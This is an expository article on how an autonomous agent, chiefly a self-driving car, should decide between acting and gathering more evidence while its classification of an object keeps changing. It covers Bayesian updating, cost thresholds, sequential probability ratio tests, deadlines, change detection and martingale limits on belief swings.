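# When an AI agent should commit to action while its beliefs keep changing

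## The choice between acting now and waiting for more evidence

An autonomous agent, a system that senses its surroundings and acts on its own, often has to act while its picture of the situation is still changing. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the software driving a test car detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. Over the next 4.4 seconds, the software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then a vehicle again, switched between those two several more times, and went on to bicycle, other and bicycle. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

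If a self-driving car brakes hard at the first sign of an obstacle, it will sometimes brake for a plastic bag and risk being hit by a car close behind. But waiting until its software is sure there is a real obstacle will sometimes leave too little time to stop.

The agent's *belief state* is everything it retains about the situation: the probabilities of the possible explanations, and estimates such as the object's position and speed. Its *classification* is the label it currently gives the object, usually the most probable explanation, and a *flip* is a change of classification from one reading to the next. A flip can occur when the belief state has hardly changed, for example when it moves from 51% vehicle and 49% bicycle to 49% vehicle and 51% bicycle.

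A *false alarm* is acting on a hazard that is not there, and a *miss* is failing to act on a real one in time. The *deadline* is the last moment at which the action still achieves its purpose. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs roughly 29 metres to stop, so its deadline for stopping short of an object is about 1.4 seconds before it would reach the object at that speed, or earlier if the brakes respond slowly. *Commitment* means starting an action that is hard or impossible to undo, or deciding to stop reconsidering it. An emergency stop in traffic is a commitment, but a light touch on the brake hardly counts as one.

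### Updating on each reading

Bayes' rule gives the standard account of how a new reading should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a reading is the probability of getting it if the hazard is real, divided by the probability of getting it if the hazard is not. Suppose that one in 200 objects moves into the car's path. Before any reading, the odds of a hazard are 1 to 199, a probability of 0.5%. A reading that is four times as probable if the object is about to cross has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the odds to 4 to 199, a probability of about 2%. If the next reading has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, the odds fall back to 1 to 199.

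Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, define belief as the logarithm of the posterior odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds by likelihood ratios into addition, so when the situation cannot change, each reading adds its log likelihood ratio to the running total.

### The one-shot threshold

A probability does not tell the agent what to do until costs come in. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C_fa the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

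expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_fa

expected cost of not acting = p × C_miss

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_fa is less than p × C_miss, and rearranging gives the rule:

act when p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

With C_fa = 1 and C_miss = 99, the threshold is 1/100, so the agent should brake for an object that is 98% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule and includes the example of a bank that can be right to refuse a large card payment even when it is most likely legitimate. The general rule also allows correct decisions to have costs. C_fa is then how much worse acting is than not acting when there is no hazard, and C_miss is how much worse not acting is than acting when there is one. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C_fa to C_miss.

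A threshold as low as 1% depends heavily on the probabilities being *calibrated*, meaning that about 2% of the things given a probability of 2% turn out to be true. Multiplying likelihood ratios preserves calibration only if the errors in the readings are independent. Successive camera frames often share the same shadow and bad angle, and an agent that treats ten such frames as independent will end up with a probability far too close to 0 or 1. Elkan describes this fault in naive Bayesian classifiers, which treat the features of an example as independent. They tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme, so Elkan suggests finding the working cutoff from data instead of using the formula.

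Even with perfect probabilities, the rule works badly when an agent applies it repeatedly. The derivation covers a single decision, but a car may face that decision ten times a second. In the example above, the probability went from 0.5% to 2% and back. If it keeps alternating like that, a car with a threshold of 1% will repeatedly brake and release. The costs of 1 and 99 include nothing for starting or abandoning an action, so the rule doesn't penalize this switching. The agent also switches most often near the threshold, where switching gains it the least because the expected costs of acting and not acting are almost equal. A common fix is to use separate thresholds for starting and ending an action, which a later section covers as hysteresis.

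The one-shot rule also leaves out the option of waiting, so it gives the same result whether the deadline is a tenth of a second or a minute away. With p = 2% and the same costs, braking now has an expected cost of 0.98 and never braking has one of 1.98, so the rule favours braking. Now suppose that a further reading will settle the question completely. If the agent waits for it, there will be no false alarm, and a miss happens only if the hazard is real and the deadline passes before the reading arrives. If q is the probability that the deadline passes first, waiting has an expected cost of 0.02 × q × 99, or 1.98q, which is less than 0.98 as long as q is below about 49%.

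Real readings are less conclusive than that, and some are not worth waiting for because they would not change the agent's decision. At a probability of 20%, a single reading that cuts the odds by a factor of four still leaves about 6%, so the agent would brake either way.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, treats at once if it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, and orders a test if it is in between. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment. When evidence keeps arriving, an agent faces this choice at every step, so it needs a *stopping rule* to determine, after each piece of evidence, whether to gather more or decide. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki,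 2015) studies the case in which each unit of time spent gathering evidence reduces the agent's utility by a constant amount. The next section works through such rules.

### Three causes of flips

How long an agent should wait also depends on why its classification keeps changing. If the readings are noisy but the situation is the same, the agent should average over the noise. If the situation has changed, as when a cyclist waiting at the kerb pushes off, it should respond quickly. If none of the available labels fits the object, it should stop relying on the label.

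Noise and change are easy to confuse. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* gives the example of a slow drive to work. The driver should take the same route tomorrow if the delay came from a broken-down lorry, but look for another if road works have begun.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, start from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a drifting quantity through imprecise measurements. After each reading the estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards what the agent has just observed:

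α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

Here w is the agent's existing uncertainty, v is how much the true value tends to shift between readings, and s is the noise in a single reading, all expressed as variances. With w = 1, v = 1 and s = 2, the estimate moves halfway to the new reading. It moves only a fifth of the way if s rises to 8, and four fifths if v rises to 7 while s stays at 2. But more noise and more change both appear at first as more widely scattered readings, and an agent that mistakes one for the other will adjust in the wrong direction. Simulations in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* show this error. Learners that could not represent noise reacted more strongly as noise increased, and learners that could not represent change reacted less as change increased.

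Piray and Daw point out that the correlation between successive readings distinguishes a real shift from noise, because a real shift carries over into the next reading and noise does not. So the agent needs at least one more reading to tell them apart. A simulation in *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) is an extreme case. A hidden average sits somewhere between 0 and 100, and occasionally there is a freak reading or a real jump. These are equally frequent, and both produce a value drawn evenly from the whole range. If readings have been hovering around 20 and one comes in at 80, that reading gives no information about which has happened. Another reading near 80 suggests a jump, while a return to 20 suggests a freak reading. The agent can wait for that next reading if it has seconds to spare, but just before a deadline it may have to act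 without knowing.

When the situation can change, an agent also has to give old evidence less weight. In the model that Glaze and colleagues use, the truth can switch between two alternatives with a fixed probability H at each step. A belief of p carries over to the next step as p(1 − H) + (1 − p)H, which can never exceed 1 − H. With H at 1%, the agent is at most 99% sure before each new reading, however long it has been watching, and a few contrary readings are enough to reverse its belief. An agent that only added up evidence would need about as much contrary evidence as it had already stored. Glaze and colleagues tested 48 people on a task of this kind, in which they judged which of two triangles had produced a star on a screen. The participants adapted to different switching rates, though imperfectly, and the rates implied by their choices correlated with the true ones at 0.72.

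By the same arithmetic, when H is 1%, the probability of a hazard carried into the next step is at least 1%, which is the braking threshold for losses of 1 and 99. An agent in a scene that changes this fast therefore needs a new reassuring reading at every step to avoid braking.

When an agent's labels do not fit what it observes, more readings of the same sort may never solve the problem. Most object detectors in use work from a fixed list of categories such as vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, according to *Beyond Known Objects* (2026). Bayesian updating does not make up for a missing category, because it only compares the explanations it is given. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* illustrates this with a test equivalent to comparing the hypothesis that a coin is fair with the hypothesis that it favours tails by some unknown amount. If the coin lands heads 20 times in a row,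 the evidence favours the fair coin by 21 to 1, although a fair coin does this only about once in a million attempts. A coin that favours heads would explain the result better, but the test did not include that hypothesis.

When two labels are about equally wrong, an agent can become confident in one of them, which is worse than staying uncertain. *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, a study of how biologists infer evolutionary trees, found that in this situation the method tends to back one model with high confidence and reject the others. An agent's labels would probably behave similarly. If neither label fits better on average, the running total of log likelihood ratios has no steady direction and wanders like the score in a long coin-tossing game, far to one side and later perhaps far to the other. The agent can be confident of "vehicle" and later confident of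 "bicycle", even though nothing in the road has changed.

One remedy is to add a label for "unknown", but with current methods, an agent that braked for every "unknown" would brake constantly. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 33 driving sequences containing things that the training labels did not cover, such as ladders, shopping carts and fallen signs, and tested how well current methods picked them out of laser scans. When the best method was set to catch 95% of the laser points on unknown objects, it also flagged about 33% of the points on familiar things. These figures are for points, not whole objects, and the methods worked from single frames, so combining frames over time might work much better.

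### What a thing is and where it is going

A car does not always need the right label. If something 5.6 metres to the side of its lane is moving towards the lane at 1.4 metres per second, it will get there in four seconds whether it is a bicycle or a runaway bin. Position and speed belong to the belief state just as the label does, and nothing forces an agent to throw them away when the label flips. (The Tempe car's software did discard an object's past positions at each change of label, and its developer later altered that, the NTSB reported; a later section covers the crash.)

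Several research groups have built systems that predict motion without identifying what is moving. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, turn recent laser scans into a series of overhead maps, correct them for the car's own movement, and predict how far the contents of each map cell will move next. They do this because methods that must first recognise an object may fail on categories missing from their training data. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) replaces the usual object classes with two, harmful and harmless, based on each object's trajectory and its position relative to the car.

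Labels are still useful because an object's current speed is a poor guide to what it will do in three seconds. A stationary child and a stationary bin have the same velocity, but the child is more likely to move. Asghar, Rummelhard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* that predictors without labels miss the complexity of road users' behaviour, while predictors that depend on labels cope badly with anything they fail to recognise. Their system uses both kinds, one to predict where vehicles will be and the other to predict which patches of ground will be occupied by any object.

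An agent can also combine the two kinds of evidence in the decision itself, by weighting the chance that each type of object will enter the car's path by the probability that the object is of that type. Suppose the chance is 3% for a vehicle, 5% for a bicycle and 4% for something unknown. If the agent's belief is 50% vehicle, 30% bicycle and 20% unknown, the overall chance is 3.8%. If the probabilities of vehicle and bicycle swap, the most likely label changes and the overall chance becomes 4.2%. With a braking threshold of 1%, the car should brake in both cases. The right action can also change while the label stays the same. Suppose a bin has a 0.1% chance of entering the path and a child has a 10% chance. If the belief is 95% bin and 5% child, the overall chance is 0.6% and the car should carry on. At 85% bin and 15% child, it is 1.6% and the car should brake, even though "bin" is still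 the most likely label.

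## Optimal stopping: when further evidence is no longer worth its cost

Abraham Wald devised the best-known stopping rule, the *sequential probability ratio test*, in April 1943, according to *Testing randomness* (2019). It is for an agent that has two possible explanations, knows how probable each reading would be under either one, and takes readings one at a time. Suppose a car's software has narrowed an object down to a bicycle or a vehicle. After each reading, the software adds the log likelihood ratio for a bicycle against a vehicle to the running total described earlier.

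The agent decides "bicycle" if the total reaches an upper boundary, log A, and "vehicle" if it falls to a lower boundary, log B. Otherwise, it takes another reading.

The boundaries follow from the error rates the designer will accept. Let α be the probability of deciding "bicycle" when the object is a vehicle, and β the probability of deciding "vehicle" when it is a bicycle. A run of readings that ends exactly on the upper boundary is A times as probable for a bicycle as for a vehicle. Adding up all such runs gives 1 − β = Aα, and the same argument at the lower boundary gives β = B(1 − α). So:

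A = (1 − β) / α

B = β / (1 − α)

If both error rates are to be 1%, A is 99 and B is 1/99.

The formulas are approximate because the total usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that one of the two error rates can therefore exceed its target, though their sum cannot exceed the sum of the targets. With targets of 1%, neither rate can pass 1.01%. More often, the agent takes a few more readings than it needed.

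Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low or lower needs fewer readings on average, whether the object is a bicycle or a vehicle. Even a test that is slower on vehicles cannot be faster on bicycles at the same accuracy. The result applies only to averages, and a single run can still take many readings.

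### Deciding at a lead of four

Suppose the readings are independent and each is right 80% of the time. A "bicycle" reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a "vehicle" reading has one of 1/4, so the two cancel and only the lead of one label over the other matters. A lead of three gives a ratio of 4³ = 64, which is below the required 99, and a lead of four gives 256. The agent therefore decides as soon as one label is four readings ahead.

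If the two labels were equally likely at the start, the odds at that point are 256 to 1, and the agent is wrong in 1 of 257 decisions (0.39%). Stopping at a lead of three would make it wrong in 1 of 65 (1.5%), which misses the target.

The agent takes an average of 6.6 readings before it stops. Each reading moves the lead one step towards the truth with probability 0.8 and one step away with probability 0.2, an average gain of 0.6 steps. The final lead averages 3.97 steps towards the truth, slightly below four because the agent occasionally stops four ahead on the wrong side. Dividing 3.97 by 0.6 gives 6.6.

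A majority vote over a fixed number of readings needs 15 readings to reduce its error rate to 0.42%. The sequential rule uses fewer than half as many on average because it stops after four readings in 41% of cases and continues only when the readings conflict. In about 3% of cases, the agent is still undecided after 14 readings. At ten readings a second, those readings take 1.4 seconds, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 28 metres.

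*A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) shows directly that a lead rule is the best one for readings of this kind. The proof turns an arbitrary rule into a lead rule through a series of small local changes and shows that the result is no worse. A lead rule treats a score of 24 to 20 exactly like a score of 4 to 0, which is correct if the readings really are 80% accurate. (A rule that demands consecutive agreeing readings, which a later section covers, would treat them very differently.) But a sensor with 80% accuracy would almost never be wrong 20 times out of 44, so an agent that reaches 24 to 20 has stronger evidence that its assumptions are wrong than that the object is a bicycle. It can detect this only if it stores the number of readings as well as the lead.

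The two boundaries need not be equally far from the starting point. Suppose a car is testing whether an object is a hazard, and its designer accepts false alarms for 1% of harmless objects but misses for only 0.01% of real hazards. Wald's formulas then put the upper boundary at about 100 and the lower one at about 1/9,900. If each reading is correct 80% of the time, the car brakes when "hazard" readings outnumber "harmless" ones by four, but dismisses the object only when "harmless" readings lead by seven.

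### When successive frames share their errors

All of this assumes that the readings are independent, but successive camera frames are not. Suppose that half the time a frame repeats the previous frame's reading, because the same shadow is still there, and otherwise it gives a fresh reading that is right 80% of the time. Any single frame is still right 80% of the time. But after a wrong frame, the next one is also wrong with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, instead of 0.2. The chance that the first four frames are all wrong rises from 0.16% to 4.3%.

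An agent that decides at a lead of four is now wrong 8.5% of the time, about 22 times as often as before, yet it is still 99.6% confident. The error rate rises further if errors persist for longer than this. In the extreme case where frames come in identical groups of four, a lead of four provides only as much evidence as one reading, and the error rate is 20%.

The remedy is to calculate each likelihood ratio given the earlier frames. In the example, a "bicycle" frame that follows another "bicycle" frame has probability 0.9 if the object is a bicycle and 0.6 if it is a vehicle, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A "bicycle" frame that follows a "vehicle" frame has probability 0.4 if the object is a bicycle and 0.1 if it is a vehicle, so it multiplies the odds by the full 4. Because a repeated frame adds little evidence, the agent needs nine agreeing frames in a row, rather than four,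 for the odds to pass 99.

Fischer and Ramdas set out the general principle, which does not require the readings to be independent. If the object is a vehicle and each new factor averages no more than 1 given everything seen so far, the probability that the running product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This limits the chance of wrongly deciding "bicycle", but it does not make the test the fastest one available. *Toward Asymptotic Optimality* (2023) notes that for dependent readings, the sequential test is optimal only asymptotically, in the limit of very strict error targets. The designer also has to measure how strongly the frames repeat each other in real recordings.

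### The price of one more reading

An error target leaves open how much time is worth spending to meet it. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, put both sides into one calculation. At each stage the agent can stop and act or take another reading, and both wrong actions and readings have a cost. Yu (2026), in *CC-AOS*, writes the problem for a limited number of readings as a recursion:

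V₀(s) = g(s)

Vₕ(s) = min { g(s), λ + E[Vₕ₋₁(s′)] }

Here s is the belief state, h is the number of readings still available, g(s) is the expected cost of deciding now, λ is the cost of a reading, s′ is the belief state after that reading, and E is the average over its possible results. The agent decides now if the first term is no larger than the second. The second term includes the value of being able to wait again, because it is calculated on the assumption that the agent will keep choosing well after the next reading.

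When readings are 80% accurate, the labels are equally likely, errors are equally harmful and the number of readings is unlimited, the solution is again a lead rule, and λ determines the size of the lead. A lead of three is best if the loss from each reading is between 0.65% and 2.3% of the loss from an error, and a lead of four is best if it is between 0.17% and 0.65%. A designer who chooses a lead of four implicitly assumes that the loss from waiting for a reading falls in the lower range, and that assumption is worth checking. For a car, the loss includes the distance it travels while waiting.

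### How a deadline draws the boundaries together

Now limit the agent to three more readings. Let an error cost 1 and a reading cost 0.01, and work backwards from the deadline.

With no readings left, the agent has to pick the leading label, however small its lead. The expected loss is 0.5 at a tie, 0.2 at a lead of one, 0.059 at a lead of two and 0.015 at a lead of three.

With one reading left and one label ahead by one, the agent should decide without taking the reading. The reading could at most produce a tie, which would give the agent no reason to switch labels, so taking it would only add 0.01 to the expected loss. At a tie, the agent should take the reading because it cuts the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.21.

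With two readings left and a lead of one, the next reading extends the lead with probability 0.68 and produces a tie with probability 0.32. The expected cost of continuing is 0.01 + 0.68 × 0.059 + 0.32 × 0.21, or 0.117, which is lower than the expected cost of stopping now, 0.2. The remaining steps use the same calculation, and the table shows the cases on either side of each boundary.

| Readings left | Lead | Cost of deciding now | Cost of reading again | Better choice |
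|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.210 | Read |
| 1 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.210 | Decide |
| 2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.117 | Read |
| 2 | 2 | 0.059 | 0.069 | Decide |
| 3 | 2 | 0.059 | 0.049 | Read |
| 3 | 3 | 0.015 | 0.025 | Decide |

The lead that the agent should require is three, then two, then one, then none. Without the deadline it would stay at three indefinitely.

An agent often doesn't know when its deadline falls. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu treat the deadline as random and prove that the two boundaries still move closer together and eventually meet. Their proof assumes that the penalty for running out of time is at least as large as the expected penalty for a blind guess, which is half the penalty for an error. If it is smaller, an undecided agent may prefer to let the deadline pass, and the range of beliefs in which it waits can widen as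 the deadline approaches.

The boundaries meet at 50% only when both errors cost the same. With the costs from the previous section, 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a miss, they meet at the one-shot threshold of 1%. Suppose that the readings cost nothing. With two 80% accurate readings left, the car should brake only if the probability of a hazard is above 14%, because below that the readings could still bring it under 1%. The threshold falls to 3.9% with one reading left and to 1% with none. A single fixed threshold therefore cannot work, since at a probability of 3% the car should wait if it has one reading left but brake if it has none.

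When readings are free, an agent also has little reason to decide early unless delay itself reduces its reward. In *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026), an agent earns the same reward for rejecting a hypothesis at any time up to the deadline. When it is testing the average of normally distributed readings, its best strategy is to use every reading and decide at the end, as in a test with a fixed number of readings.

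### When the agent does not know how much the choice matters

So far the agent has known how much it would lose by making an error. In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, the published version of the working paper on sequential sampling mentioned earlier, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) study an agent that does not know this. The agent chooses between two options of unknown value, such as two houses. It receives a noisy stream of evidence about each and loses a constant amount for each unit of time before it chooses. If it picks the worse option, it also loses the difference in value.

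If an agent knows how much two options differ in value but not which is better, it faces Wald's problem, and the decision boundaries stay constant. Evidence that is still balanced after a long time must then be noise, so the agent is as uncertain as when it started. If the agent does not know the size of the difference, such evidence means that the options are probably about equally good. A mistake would then do little harm, so more study is not worthwhile. The gap in estimated value that the agent should require before choosing therefore falls steadily towards zero.

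For large t, the required gap at time t is approximately:

k(t) ≈ 1 / [ 2cα² (1/σ₀² + t/α²)² ]

Here c is the cost per unit of time, σ₀² is the variance of the agent's initial belief about each option's value, and α² is the noise in the evidence (α is no longer an error rate). With σ₀ and α both equal to 1 and c equal to 0.05, the expression becomes 10/(1 + t)². At time 9, the leading option needs to be only 0.1 ahead, which means the agent is about 59% sure that it is the better one. By time 19, the figures are 0.025 and 53%, which is close to chance.

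Fudenberg and colleagues fitted this approximate boundary to data from choice experiments, and it described more participants than a constant boundary or an exponentially falling one. The model also predicts that slow choices will be less accurate than fast ones when averaged over many problems, even though a slow chooser has seen more evidence. People decide easy problems early because the evidence is clear, so slow choices tend to involve hard problems.

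This argument does not apply to an agent that knows a miss would be catastrophic. If a car's software still can't tell after two seconds whether a shape is a person or a plastic bag, hitting a person would be just as serious as it was at the start. A 50% probability of a person is also far above the one-shot braking threshold of 1%, so braking is clearly better even though the evidence is evenly balanced.

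An agent that knows the stakes but not how informative its evidence is can still learn from long indecision that its sensor is not much use here. Fudenberg and colleagues discuss earlier work on this case by John Bather and by Jan Drugowitsch and colleagues. The boundaries fall in this case too, though more slowly, because an agent that has learned little so far should expect to learn little more. A car in fog that has been undecided for two seconds has good reason to stop waiting for clearer evidence from its camera. But it should then choose by expected loss, which favours braking, rather than pick whichever label is slightly ahead.

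### When the situation changes during the watch

Wald's test assumes that one explanation is true throughout. A cyclist who waits at the kerb and then sets off breaks that assumption. Suppose each reading is "still" or "moving" and is right 80% of the time. If the cyclist sets off after 50 readings, an agent that only adds up evidence needs about 50 more readings (five seconds at ten readings a second) before the evidence for "still" and "moving" is balanced again.

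E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published a simple solution in 1954, the *cumulative sum test*. The agent adds up the evidence for a change as before but never lets the total fall below zero:

total = max(0, previous total + log likelihood ratio of the new reading)

However long the cyclist has stood still, the agent has no large store of old evidence to overcome. It raises the alarm when the total reaches a chosen height. In the example, each "moving" reading adds one step and each "still" reading removes one, unless the total is already at zero. The height sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay, shown here for ten independent readings a second:

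| Height for alarm | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 56 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
| 5 steps | 3.8 minutes | 0.78 seconds |
| 6 steps | 15 minutes | 0.94 seconds |
| 7 steps | 61 minutes | 1.11 seconds |

The delays assume the worst case, in which the total is at zero when the change happens. Each additional step makes false alarms about four times rarer and adds about 0.17 seconds of delay, or 3.3 metres at 20 metres per second. Adding steps is worthwhile as long as the deadline allows the extra delay. Correlated frames would make false alarms much more frequent than the table shows, for the same reason that they make the lead-of-four rule unreliable.

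Page's test doesn't use how often changes occur. In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a Bayesian version, known as *quickest detection*, in which a change has a fixed probability H of happening at each step. The agent tracks the probability p that the change has already happened. Between readings, p rises to p + (1 − p)H, and then the agent applies Bayes' rule to the new reading. To minimize the probability of a false alarm plus a fixed penalty for each step of delay, the agent should raise the alarm when p passes a constant threshold. The larger the penalty for delay, the lower the threshold.

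With H at 1%, a long run of "still" readings lowers p to about 0.3% and no further. Four "moving" readings in a row then raise it to 5%, 21%, 52% and 82%. If delay is harmful enough to put the threshold at 20%, the agent raises the alarm at the second of these readings. With a threshold of 80%, it waits for the fourth. If the designer overestimates H, the agent will react quickly and raise many false alarms, because it assigns too high a probability to a change at each step.

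### Slowing down to buy time

The agents in these models can only commit or wait, but a car can also slow down. Doing so sacrifices little, is easy to reverse, and postpones the deadline for deciding.

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an unidentified object 50 metres ahead. Braking hard at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 28.6 metres to stop, so it has 1.07 seconds before it must brake, enough for ten readings at ten a second. If it starts slowing gently at once, at 2 metres per second squared, it has 1.63 seconds before it must brake hard, enough for 16 readings. Under the lead-of-four rule, the six extra readings reduce the chance that it is still undecided at the deadline from 9.7% to 1.6%. If the object is harmless, the car has lost about 3 metres per second of speed.

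In the recursion, slowing down is a third option. If it costs κ and adds k readings before the deadline, then:

Vₕ(s) = min { g(s), λ + E[Vₕ₋₁(s′)], κ + λ + E[Vₕ₊ₖ₋₁(s′)] }

In the three-step example, suppose the agent has one reading left and can slow down to get two more. At a tie, its expected cost is 0.21 with one reading left and 0.127 with three, so it should slow down if that costs less than 0.083, or about 8% of the cost of an error. The figure is the same at a lead of one. At a lead of two it is only about 0.01, and at a lead of three the extra readings are worth nothing because the agent would decide at once anyway. Slowing down is therefore most useful when the agent's belief is least settled, and its usefulness does not depend on having the right label. Frazier and Yu prove more generally that making a deadline less urgent never raises the expected cost, again assuming that running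 out of time costs at least half as much as an error.

A car that slows down every time its classification changes will irritate its passengers and may surprise the driver behind, so it also needs a threshold for slowing down, though a much lower one than for an emergency stop. The extra frames it gains by slowing down may also be less informative than they seem, since the car takes them from nearly the same place as the earlier ones. If half of all frames repeat the one before, as in the earlier example, six more agreeing frames multiply the odds by about 11, compared with 4,096 if the frames were independent.

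## How often a sound belief can reverse

The stopping rules in the previous section work only if the agent's probabilities are sound. An engineer can partly check this from a log of the probabilities alone, because a sound probability for a fixed fact rarely has several large reversals.

### Why the next change averages zero

Suppose a car's software gives an object a 20% probability of being a bicycle, and its next reading will be right 80% of the time. A "bicycle" reading would raise the probability to 50%, and the opposite reading would lower it to 5.9%. The agent should expect a "bicycle" reading with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. Its next probability therefore averages:

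0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 5.9% = 20%

A *martingale* is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value, whatever came before. A Bayesian agent's probability for a fixed proposition is always a martingale. Denain and Steinhardt explain why in *Beliefs Across Time*: if the agent expected new information to raise its probability on average, it should have raised the probability already. In the example, a fall is more likely than a rise, but the rise would be about twice as large, so the expected change is zero.

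Denain and Steinhardt give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain on Friday at 80% every Monday and at 20% every Tuesday. It cannot rain on both 80% and 20% of Fridays, so we can tell without checking the weather that at least one set of forecasts is wrong.

### The probability of a large swing

Davis (2013), in *Bounding changes in probability over time*, starts from a simple observation. Let p be the agent's present probability for "bicycle", and let Y be the event that further readings raise it to a higher value, q. The probability that Y happens and the object is a bicycle is P(Y) × q. That cannot exceed p, which is the probability that the object is a bicycle with or without Y. So:

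P(Y) ≤ p / q

A rise from 20% to 80% therefore has a probability of at most 1 in 4, however many readings the agent takes. The same argument applied to "not a bicycle" limits the probability of a fall from p to q to (1 − p)/(1 − q). A return from 80% to 20% therefore also has a probability of at most 1 in 4, and the round trip at most 1 in 16. These limits hold even if the readings are dependent, as long as the agent accounts for the dependence correctly.

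For swings of a given size, the limit on a round trip is highest when the swings are centred on 50%. This leads to Davis's theorem. For an even number n of alternating swings, each of size at least a:

probability ≤ ((1 − a) / (1 + a))ⁿ

With a = 0.5, the most likely swings are between 25% and 75%. Each contributes a factor of 1/3, so the probability of six such swings is at most 1 in 729.

| Size of each swing | Two swings | Four swings | Six swings |
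|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 2.3 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 81 | 1 in 729 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 81 | 1 in 6,561 | 1 in 531,441 |

Davis also proves that the limit can't be lowered and still hold in every case. In one of his examples, a person takes random steps along a line with barriers at 0 and 50. From position 49, the chance of ending at 0 is 2%, and from position 1 it is 98%. The chance of getting from 49 to 1 before hitting a barrier is 1 in 49, which is exactly p/q.

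An engineer who uses this limit should choose the two levels in advance, say 25% and 75%, and count crossings between them. Picking out peaks and troughs afterwards produces more swings than the formula allows. If a sound belief starts at 50% and moves in tiny steps until it reaches certainty, the log has about a 1 in 5 chance of containing a rise of at least 50 percentage points followed by a fall of at least that size, well above 1 in 9.

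Leike and Hutter (2014), in *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales*, reach a similar result from the general theory of martingales. Their limit on the probability is the square root of Davis's, so it only guarantees that the chance of six swings of 0.5 is below 1 in 27. They also show that the expected number of swings of size a is at most 1/a, or two for swings of 0.5.

### Comparing movement with learning

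Counting large swings ignores everything smaller. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use every change. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at certainty, and they measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a Bayesian, the two must balance on average:

expected sum of (change in p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

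This follows from the martingale property. If p′ is the next probability and its average is p, both sides equal the average of p′² minus p².

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate it with two tosses of a fair coin and the proposition that both will land heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

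To use this as a test, suppose a car's software initially gives each of 1,000 objects a 10% probability of being a cyclist, and people later identify them all. The initial uncertainty is 0.09 per object, so the squared changes in probability, including the final jump to the truth, should add up to about 90. If they add up to 180, the total is twice what the learning justified.

A single log can also give reason to suspect that a belief is unsound. If a sound belief starts at 50% and the truth eventually comes out, its expected total movement is 0.25. The probability of total movement above 5 is then at most 5%, because a higher probability would push the average above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the 5% cutoff can be lowered to about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests it can be lowered to 1.31.

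By this test, the probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 moved 20% more than they should have. Forecasters whose probabilities moved too much in the first half of a year tended to have the same problem in the second. An algorithm's running odds on baseball games moved about 7% too little.

Squaring makes the movement test sensitive to jumps. One jump of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the movement, but ten steps of 0.05 in the same direction add only 0.025. A belief that swings in small steps can therefore pass the movement test and still cross between 25% and 75% far too often, so both checks are worth running.

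### When to repair the belief model

If an agent's probability for a fixed fact keeps making large swings, the cause may be the way the agent forms its beliefs. In that case, waiting for the probability to settle will not help.

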